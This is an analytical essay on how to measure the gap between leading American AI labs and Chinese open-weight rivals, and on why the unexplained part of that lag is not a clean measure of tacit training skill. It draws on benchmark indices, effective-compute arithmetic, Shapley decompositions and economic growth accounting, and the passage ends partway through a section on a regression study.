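# How much of a rival AI lab's lag is due to tacit training skill rather than chips, data or talent

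## What "months behind" measures and what can cause it

When companies train large AI models, one reaches a new ability first and the others follow weeks or months later. In recent years the leaders have been American, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best-known companies behind them are Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which mostly release their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. People usually describe the gap between the two groups in time. If a rival is "four months behind", its lag is four months, meaning it reaches a capability four months after the leader.

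How long a lag lasts depends on its cause. A lag caused by a chip shortage will last as long as the shortage, but one caused by the unwritten know-how of the leading lab's researchers could start to shrink as soon as a few of them change employers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Chips may explain some of this lag, since Chinese firms have far fewer of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. But Moonshot may also have had weaker data or fewer able researchers. It may have had to wait for Anthropic's model to be released before it could learn from that model's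 outputs. Or its staff may have lacked a feel for training that Anthropic's staff had. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model has the same base as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, but Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reworked the training software to make the extra computing effective. Because Moonshot increased computing and improved its methods in the same release, the model's history doesn't show which cause explains the lag.

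### Tacit skill and codified knowledge

Some of what a lab knows is codified knowledge, meaning methods that outsiders can get from papers, code, documents or released models without help from the people who made them. The design of Kimi K3 is an example. In its announcement, Moonshot named two changes to how information flows through the network, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, and said that the model has 896 specialised sub-networks, of which 16 are active at once. Anyone can inspect the result in the released weights.

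Tacit skill is know-how for training models that people and teams have but have not written down in a form others can follow. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter's account of conversations in Beijing in early 2026, gives the example of "taste", a developer's ability to choose which dataset to train on, which tasks to put first and which benchmark to aim for. Two teams with the same papers and chips can make different choices, and the team that chooses well may be unable to explain how.

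The line between the two is hard to draw. *On Kimi K3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that its design changes, "together with refined training and data recipes", made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing into capability. The announcement did not give the recipes. They may be written down in a company file, in which case they are a trade secret, which falls between the two definitions, and one leak would pass them on. Or they may consist of many small judgements that nobody wrote down. An outsider cannot tell which, and the 2.5 figure combines the effects of the public design and the private recipes.

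### The candidate causes

| Cause | How it would delay a rival |
|---|---|
| Training compute (arithmetic operations in the final training run) | The rival cannot afford a run as large as the leader's until it has more chips or cheaper methods |
| Experiment compute (computing for trial runs and research) | The rival tests fewer ideas each month and finds the good ones later |
| Data | The rival waits for a seller's exclusive deal with the leader to end, or has to make its own |
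| Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger model) | The rival cannot begin until the leader's model is available, and blocked accounts slow it down |
| Talent | Fewer able researchers work on fewer problems at once |
| Codified methods | The leader stops publishing, so the rival has to rediscover the method |
| Tacit skill | The rival has the papers and the chips but loses months to mistakes an experienced team would avoid |
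| Release timing | A lab holds back a finished model, so the release date is later than the date of the capability |

Unlike the other causes, distillation mostly shortens a lag, while limited access to the leader's outputs lengthens it. Several other rows overlap. A researcher hired from the leader brings a rival both talent and tacit skill. Labs also build skill by running experiments, so a lab with little compute for experiments today may have less skill next year.

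Some of the lag may come simply from the terms on which labs buy data. People in the industry told AI Proem that a leading lab might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled training data, with one or two months of exclusivity. Chinese labs could then buy a portion for $1–2 million. If this is right, the exclusivity period accounts for a month or two of the lag. The account is second-hand and off the record, and the newsletter itself warns against relying on it too heavily. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes large-scale production of synthetic data and a reinforcement-learning stage of its own, which is much more work than buying a dataset.

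When a small or poorly equipped lab does well, it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from skill. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation for how Z.ai's comparatively small model GLM-5.3 could match leading American ones is that Z.ai is very good at the work, having built models of this line since 2021, longer than almost anyone. That may well be true, but long experience also brings accumulated code, data and experimental results, and a history of releases doesn't show how many months each of them saved.

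### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an essay written just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, distinguishes two meanings of "seven months behind." The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level, which can be calculated from past scores alone. The forward-looking lag is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. It is a forecast that depends on assumptions about the rival's future chips, staff and methods.

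The two come apart whenever the labs move at different speeds. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ points on some scale, and that the leader gains *g* points a year and the rival *h*. If both keep to straight lines, then:

backward-looking lag = Δ / *g*

forward-looking lag = Δ / *h*

According to the essay's estimates, Anthropic's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by 13.8. At those rates, if Moonshot is five points behind, Anthropic reached Moonshot's current score 2.4 months ago, and Moonshot will need 4.3 months to reach Anthropic's current score. Both figures are valid measures of the gap, but "two months behind" does not mean that Moonshot will draw level in two months.

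On the day a rival releases a model, the backward-looking lag equals the lag for the capability the model has just reached. The backward-looking lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, as Mowshowitz points out, and drops at once when that release comes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, though Moonshot's skill and chip supply could have stayed the same.

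### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and each one covers only a narrow range of difficulty. A weak model scores near zero on a hard benchmark and a strong model scores near 100% on an easy one, so neither result tells models apart. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from a research group that tracks AI progress, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. For each model *m* and benchmark *b* they assume

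score(*m*, *b*) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once: 1,324 of them in the paper, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models need never have sat the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did sit. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues pin it to one benchmark, and the public ECI stretches it into more readable numbers. GPT-4 had about 126 on the ECI in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 about 152 in December 2025.

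The analyst then has to decide which date counts as the leader's match, because models come out at intervals and rarely have equal scores. Counting from the US model that scored just above the rival gives a shorter lag than counting from the one just below. Another option is to fit a smooth line through each side's record models and measure the distance between the lines, which evens out lucky releases but also hides real breaks in the trend. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how much time has passed since the best US model was last at or below it, treating scores within one point as equal.

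A small error in a model's ECI score can become a large error in its estimated lag in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives Kimi K3 a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Leading models gained roughly two points a month in 2026, so that interval is about two months wide, not counting any uncertainty from the choice of method for measuring lag.

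A more serious problem, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that one number cannot describe a model that is good at some things and poor at others. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on a test of fixing software, and worse on a test of identifying locations from images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A rival that copies one of these profiles will have a different lag for each skill.

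### How far the measure moves the answer

Kimi K3 has had more measurements than most models, and they do not agree.

| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 | same |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 (95 days) | Raschka |
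| ECI, nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| ECI, fitted trends | 6.1 | same |
| Quality of pretraining only | about 8 | Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's or Z.ai's own trend | 8.6–8.8 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview, on the trend of all Chinese models | 11 | same |

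Much of the spread comes from what each index contains. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, gives 58% of the weight in its main index to agent tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself) and short programming problems. The essay describes this index as a measure of everyday usefulness and makes the case for the ECI instead, because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. The ECI seems the better choice for studying what causes a lag, since a lab can train for popular coding tests and catch up on them quickly while its general ability trails.

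Greenblatt assessed Kimi K3 by stage of training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text; post-training then shapes how it behaves and solves problems. Greenblatt judged pretraining by the mathematics the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and placed it about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Mowshowitz thinks post-training is closer to the leaders, partly because of distillation, and puts the whole model at least four months behind and probably six. If so, a single figure for the lag averages the lags in two stages, which may have quite different causes.

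The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private ones. The sample is small, at about 110 data points, but the difference is what one would expect if labs tune their models, on purpose or not, to tests they can see.

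Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, based on models released through December 2025. The gap ranged from four months to 14, and was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. For open-weight models alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and a later Epoch AI analysis found a lag of four months, or eight ECI points, between January and May 2026.

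Those eight points matter more than the four months. The leading score rose by about 26 points in the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, or less than a point a month. Eight points in four months is more than twice that pace. A month of lag therefore represents a larger gap in ability in 2026 than it did in 2024, and a lab can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows. Scores jumped again in the autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, and three weeks later Bogaart and colleagues reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

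Lags can also be measured for individual skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Jaeho Lee and Barry rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 and found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported a similar lag in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did best on narrow tasks. On a simulated multi-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

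The July essay forecast that Z.ai would match Mythos Preview's general score around 31 December 2026, with a 90% interval starting on 24 October. By 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete working cyberattacks by itself. This dangerous skill therefore arrived before the forecast interval for general ability began. That does not refute the forecast, which concerned the overall score, but it shows that a general lag is a poor guide to the lag in any particular skill.

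In the most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind. The American open model therefore trailed the Chinese one by about three months, which is hard to explain if a country's stock of chips decides everything. The gap also looks different on another index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model first appeared in October, it scored 55 on the main Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

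### Release dates are not capability dates

All these lags run from one release to another, because outsiders seldom know when a lab finished a model. A lab may hold a finished model back for safety tests or for commercial reasons, or because it cannot yet serve the model to many customers. If *holding time* is the wait between having the capability and releasing it, then:

measured lag = true lag + rival's holding time − leader's holding time

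A leader that waits longer than its rival to release its models therefore looks less far ahead than it is. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* says this is probably the usual case, and gives a rough guess that more thorough safety testing at US labs could make the true gap a month longer than it appears.

The choice of start date can change the measured lag by more than three months, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's staff could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, but gave access only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI, to the public. The July essay predicts that Moonshot will reach the Mythos Preview score on 23 December 2026. The forward-looking lag is 8.6 months if counted from the announcement, as the essay does, 9.9 months from the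 first use by staff, and about 6.5 months from the public release of Fable 5. Each lab's skill, chips and data are the same in all three figures. The February date is also uncertain, since the version that staff first used may not have been the one that Anthropic later announced.

Rivals hold models back too. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers through its own service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, but released the weights only on 4 November, 64 days after. Before releasing them, according to Maier, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it. Which date is used changes the measured lag by 12 days, almost a fifth of the 64. How long Anthropic held Fable 5.1 before release is not public. If it was six weeks, the time between staff access to Mythos Preview and its announcement, and Moonshot held its own model back only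 for the 12 days before it released the weights, then the true lag was 64 − 12 + 42 = 94 days, 30 more than the 64 between the public releases of Fable 5.1 and Kimi's weights.

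## Why the unexplained part of a lag is not a measure of tacit skill

Subtracting the effects of every measured cause from a lag leaves a residual, which includes the effects of unmeasured causes and the errors in estimating the measured ones, as well as any effect of tacit skill. So if an analyst takes a lag in months, already corrected for holding times, and subtracts the months attributed to the rival's shortage of chips, the remainder is not a measure of tacit skill. For AI labs, the estimation errors are large enough to change the conclusion from "the rival lacks skill" to "the rival has more skill than the leader".

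### From a compute gap to months

The usual accounting relies on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer uses it. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, better methods or data reduce the compute a lab needs to reach a given capability, so a lab that now needs a third as much is in the same position as one that has tripled its compute.

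Write C for a lab's training compute and A for its efficiency, so that its effective compute is C × A. Assume that capability depends only on effective compute, and that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. If the rival's model today matches the leader's model of *T* years ago, the leader's effective compute has since grown by *g* to the power *T*:

*g*^*T* = (C_leader × A_leader) / (C_rival × A_rival)

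Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives

lag in months = 12 × [ ln(C_leader / C_rival) + ln(A_leader / A_rival) ] / ln *g*

This is the backward-looking lag, because it uses the leader's growth rate. It is the sum of two terms, both in months, one from the compute ratio and one from the efficiency ratio. If the rival is more efficient than the leader, the efficiency term is negative and shortens the lag.

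Efficiency in this formula includes published methods, data and distillation as well as tacit know-how. Data alone can make a large difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At their largest scale, the newest data reduced the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, while the newest model recipe reduced it only 3.7-fold. A lab that bought better data would therefore look more efficient even if its staff had become no more skilled.

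### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose the leader has ten times the rival's training compute, the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and the rival is seven months behind.

A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which R1 came close to matching. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months.

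The compute gap alone would put the rival 12 × ln 10 / ln 12 = 11.1 months behind. The actual lag is seven months, so all other factors combined reduce it by 4.1 months. This means the rival gets about 2.3 times as much out of each unit of computing as the leader does.

Some of that advantage comes from training on the leader's outputs. If distillation doubles the rival's efficiency, it saves the rival 3.3 months and leaves −0.8 months for missing skill, which would make the rival slightly better than the leader at everything else. If distillation triples efficiency, the part left is +1.2 months. If it multiplies efficiency by five, the part left is +3.7 months, more than half of the lag. Epoch AI offers only a weak guess that the gain is "several-fold", so the sign of the skill term depends on an input that nobody has measured well. Even the +3.7 months would include the effects of weaker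 data and of methods the leader has written down but not published.

Distillation also fits the formula badly. Epoch AI points out that it reduces the computing a lab needs to match the level of a larger existing model, but doesn't enable the lab to go higher. The multiplier should therefore shrink as the rival gets closer to the model it is learning from.

Errors in the compute ratio distort the remainder just as much. If the true gap is fivefold or twentyfold instead of tenfold, the remainder rises or falls by 3.3 months. Analysts also have to choose whose chips to count. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold gap. In its scenario, however, China pools its chips and puts 10% of the world's supply into a single project, while the leading American company has 15–20%.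 At *g* = 12, a fivefold gap is worth 7.8 months, but a gap of 1.5 to 2 times is worth only two to three. This is why it forecasts a lag of just three to six months despite the large gap between the countries.

### How fast the leader moves

The value *g* = 12 is roughly the product of two older growth rates, 4.1-fold a year for training compute and 2.83-fold a year for pretraining efficiency. Both appear in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

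Multiplying the two central figures gives *g* = 50. A tenfold compute gap then accounts for 7.1 months, almost exactly the observed lag, so the net effect of everything else is about zero. The table shows how much of a seven-month lag remains after subtracting the effect of the compute gap, with training compute growing fivefold a year.

| Efficiency growth a year | *g* | Months due to a tenfold compute gap | Left over, no distillation | Distillation ×2 | Distillation ×3 | Distillation ×5 |
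|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 12.0 | −5.0 | −1.4 | +0.7 | +3.4 |
| 2.4× | 12 | 11.1 | −4.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| 10× | 50 | 7.1 | −0.1 | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.9 |
| 50× | 250 | 5.0 | +2.0 | +3.5 | +4.4 | +5.5 |

At the current best guess for *g*, the remainder is positive at every distillation factor shown, so the rival seems to be missing something. But the remainders also depend on the starting lag. With Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models in early 2026, every remainder in the table falls by three months, and several positive ones turn negative.

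The efficiency growth rate is the least reliable number here, partly because analysts define it differently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year agree only by coincidence. Two of them concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, estimates that the computing needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That rate applies to followers, who can see what the leader has done. The formula requires the leader's own rate, which may well be lower.

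Some of the estimates are also circular for this purpose. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, admits that one of his statistical models gave every lab the same software quality at any given date. An analyst who uses *g* from such a model to calculate how much labs differ in efficiency has already assumed that they don't. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the estimated growth rate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

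More fundamentally, efficiency can depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older kind, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. A lab with few chips can therefore gain less from a method like the Transformer than a lab with many, even if both use it equally well. The formula would attribute that difference to efficiency, even though it is caused by chips.

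The same effect makes *g* depend on the starting point. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger modern Transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to a plain Transformer. If all of the leader's measured efficiency growth were of this kind, two labs with the same methods would differ only in computing power, and the relevant *g* would be 5. A tenfold gap would then correspond to a lag of 17 months rather than seven. This is an extreme case, and the experiments behind it used tiny models, with under 30 million parameters.

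### When causes need each other

The formula also assumes that a shortage of compute delays a lab by the same number of months however skilled the lab is. Patel and Han give a reason to doubt this. They think many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. As training runs grow, updates to the network can grow uncontrollably, memory runs out, and methods that worked on a small cluster fail. Having many chips and knowing how to keep a huge run working are therefore each of little use without the other.

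A hypothetical rival is 12 months behind the leader. Having the leader's chips alone would cut its lag to 8 months, and having the leader's know-how alone would cut it to 10. Having both would eliminate the lag.

| Order in which the rival catches up | Months due to compute | Months due to know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then know-how | 4 | 8 |
| Know-how, then compute | 10 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 7 | 5 |

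The analyst will attribute either two or eight months of the lag to know-how, depending on which deficit they remove first. Both calculations use the same four lags, so the facts give no reason to prefer either order.

The averages in the bottom row are Shapley values. The Shapley decomposition divides a joint result among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every possible order. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give the general formula. For *n* causes, the share of cause *j* is

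share of *j* = Σ [ *k*! (*n* − *k* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*s* with *j*) − *f*(*s*) ]

The sum runs over every set *s* of causes that leaves out *j*. The number of causes in *s* is *k*, and *f*(*s*) is the number of months the rival saves when it has the leader's level of those causes. With two causes, both weights are one half, so know-how's share is ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5 months.

The method's shares add up to the total and don't depend on the order in which causes are removed, and a cause that never changes the result gets a share of zero. The method splits an interaction between two causes equally, as Audoly and colleagues show with a small example. In the case above, compute alone saves four months and know-how alone saves two, so six of the 12 months disappear only when the rival has both. Each cause gets three of those six. This is a fair way to divide credit, but the equal split comes from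 the rule, not from any evidence about the lab.

The share credited to know-how can also depend on how the analyst labels the other causes. Suppose the analyst divides compute into training compute and experiment compute, and the six shared months disappear only if the rival has both kinds as well as know-how. The six months are now split among three causes instead of two, so know-how is credited with 2 + 2 = 4 months instead of five, although nothing about the lab has changed. Treating the two kinds of compute as a group, an extension that Audoly and colleagues also describe, restores the five months, but whether to group them is again the analyst's choice.

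The formula is also hard to fill in, because it requires a lag for each combination of causes, which means four lags for two causes and 64 for six. Only one of these can be observed for a given lab at a given date. A Shapley value also only divides credit among causes, while a lab or a government may want to know how much a particular change would shorten the lag. Hiring the leader's best people would save this imaginary rival two months if it still lacked chips and eight if it had just obtained them, but the Shapley value is the average of the two, five months, which is not the saving in either case.

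The order in which causes are counted also matters when they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several design improvements one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together produced a gain of only 7.9-fold. In Patel and Han's results, the effects of better data and better recipes on test scores mostly add up, and adding them accounts for 88% of the variation between models. In terms of computing saved, however, their joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold found by multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes. Better data therefore gives a 12-fold gain by itself, but only about a fourfold gain to a lab that already has the better recipe.

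### The residual in economics

Economists met the same problem in the 1950s, when they tried to explain why countries grow richer. The standard method, which Robert Solow set out in 1957, subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × labour growth) − (capital's share of income × capital growth)

The result is known as the Solow residual. Solow's paper gave the method its theory, but others had already found that the residual was very large. *Resource and Output Trends in the United States since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) compared the American economy of 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Output per head had roughly quadrupled, while hours worked per head had fallen slightly and capital per head had tripled. The two inputs were weighted by their shares of national income, and labour's share was about three times capital's,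 so the combined input per head had risen by only 14%. Looking back in the 1990s, Abramovitz put the unexplained part at 90% of the growth in output per head (*Search for the Sources of Growth*).

Abramovitz called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" and did not claim that it measured technology. He listed reasons to expect that better accounting would reduce it. Total labour and capital had grown greatly, and a larger economy may get more from each unit of input. His figures also left out spending on education, health and research, which raises later output much as a new machine does. The base period mattered too, because weighting the inputs by their relative value in the 1870s instead of the 1920s raised their measured growth per head from 14% to 44%.

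Each of these cautions also applies to AI. A method may help large training runs more than small ones. An analyst who counts the final training run but leaves out years of trial runs and purchased data makes the same mistake as an economist who leaves out schools. The answer also depends on the baseline, as it does in the work of Gundlach and colleagues.

Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, recalls that the pioneers considered the large residual an embarrassment, yet attributed it to technical change and other gains in efficiency. Anyone who calls the unexplained part of an AI lag "tacit skill" is also assigning a cause to a residual, with much poorer data.

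Economists have found a way to test whether the residual measures technology alone. If it does, it should not change when demand for a product changes or when inputs become scarcer. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that it fails this test in a great many industries. The most likely reason is that the method assumes competitive markets and no gains from size, and many industries meet neither assumption. An analyst could test a lab's supposed skill the same way, by checking whether it changes when only the lab's supply of chips changes.

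### How skill depends on chips and talent

A lab's tacit skill would probably change with its compute, because labs acquire skill by running experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers learn which ones these are by trying them on large runs. According to Epoch AI, AI labs spend most of their computing budget on experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy much of what the leaders do. An analyst who counts only the compute for the final training run will mistake the effects of too few experiments for a separate lack of skill.

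The strength of this effect depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how far firms switch from one input to another when relative prices change. Each input can largely replace the other if σ is well above 1, but neither is much use alone if σ is close to 0.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for research computing and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. During those years computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used much more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing, they got σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and computing good substitutes. They also counted experiments close to the size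 of the newest models instead of raw computing. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay because the models kept growing, and σ came out at −0.10, statistically no different from zero. That estimate would mean that researchers achieve almost nothing new without large experiments.

The data cannot distinguish between the two. Labs do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, at every lab in every year. They warn that this assumption could make the estimate for large experiments badly wrong, because it fixes the number of such experiments in advance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats the question as open a year later. The AI Futures Project leans heavily towards a bottleneck. In its model, a research staff a thousand times larger, with everyone as good as today's best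 researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold because the staff must wait for computing to test their ideas. However, that figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than any lab's records.

Talent is just as hard to separate from skill, since a researcher hired from the leader brings both. A staff count shows only one more person, and Whitfill and Wu's model, for example, treats all researchers as equally good. Money and chips also affect where researchers work. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and still finds a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. The labs with the most computing power can therefore also hire more of the people who know how to use it. Some researchers move the other way, such as from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral, and take their know-how to a lab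 with fewer chips.

A shortage of chips can also make a lab more efficient, because it gives the lab a strong reason to look for methods that save computing. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's work on more efficient attention and reinforcement learning as examples. A lab with far larger training runs loses more if a risky method fails, so it may stick to proven methods. If the tenfold shortage of chips in the worked example itself drove the rival to double its efficiency, the shortage would set the rival back 7.8 months overall instead of 11.1. The analyst could credit the 3.3 months to the rival's skill or subtract them from the delay caused by the shortage, and both descriptions would be correct. Epoch AI doubts that chip-poor labs innovate faster on balance, given how much computing experiments need, but a shortage can slow a lab's progress overall and still push it to become more efficient.

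Selection exaggerates the pattern, because a lab with few chips and little skill rarely gets close enough to the frontier to appear in a comparison of the leading models. The chip-poor labs that analysts study are the ones that made up for the shortage somehow, so their efficiency is a poor guide to what a typical lab would do with so few chips.

### The time a training run takes

Part of a lag may come from the time it takes to train a model, rather than from skill or chips. Epoch AI points out that even if a rival understood a new method on the day the leader released it, training a model with it might take three months, while the leader continued to improve its models. More chips would shorten a run of a given size, but labs have mostly used them for bigger runs and have also trained for longer.

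The formula has no term for this delay, so the delay is counted in the efficiency ratio. At *g* = 12, the leader's effective compute grows 1.86-fold in three months, so a three-month delay makes the rival appear to use its compute little more than half as well as the leader. In the worked example with threefold distillation, the remainder was +1.2 months. Subtracting three months for the run changes it to −1.8, and the rival then looks more skilled than the leader instead of slightly less skilled. The full three months apply only if the rival had to wait for the leader's release to start. A rival loses less time if it was already working on the same idea, or if it can add the method in post-training without repeating the long first stage.

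### What would isolate skill

Measuring how much of a lag is caused by skill requires cases where skill changes while the other causes stay the same, or the reverse. A regression on existing models can adjust for training compute and release date, but the labs it compares still differ in many other ways.

One way to isolate the effect of skill is to compare two teams that have the same chips, data and papers, where only one has trained a large model before. Hiring a group of experienced researchers can also show the effect if the lab doesn't buy a new cluster or dataset at the same time, but labs that hire aggressively tend to spend more on chips and data too. Older industries offer cleaner cases, such as the American shipyards that built Liberty ships to a single standard design during the Second World War.

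The alternative is to hold the team fixed and change what it works with. A government may tighten its export rules, or a leading lab may block a rival's accounts, which cuts off distillation. If the rival's lag then grows, the increase shows how much the lost input had helped that team. A lab that suddenly obtains as many chips as the leader is even more informative, because a shortage of chips cannot explain any lag that persists, though data, unpublished methods or the time training takes still could.

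When a lab gains or loses chips, the effect on its released models takes at least one training run to appear. The team's skill doesn't stay the same for long, because a lab that loses chips starts looking for savings at once and a lab that gains them starts learning from larger experiments. An analyst who measures too early will therefore see no effect, and one who measures late will see the effect of the chips mixed with the effect of what the team has learned.

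The result also depends on which lab is studied. In the 12-month example, the know-how of experienced staff would cut the lag by two months if they joined a lab with few chips, and by eight if the same staff joined one with plenty. Each figure would be correct for that lab, but an estimate for rivals in general needs cases of both kinds.

Finally, people who change jobs bring written know-how as well as tacit skill. To separate the two, a study would need to compare a lab that received only the leader's documents with one that also received the people who wrote them. The difference in how soon the two labs caught up would show how much the people added. That contribution would be tacit skill if the documents were complete and the newcomers were no more capable than the existing staff.

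## Statistical decompositions of model performance

If two developers use the same amount of training compute in the same year and one model scores higher, something other than chips explains the difference. A regression on many models can estimate how large such differences are on average. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses one on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 to test whether the leading developers have better techniques or just more computing power.

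### The regression

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Most scores came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They calculated training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Their equation is

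ln( *y* / (1 − *y*) ) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

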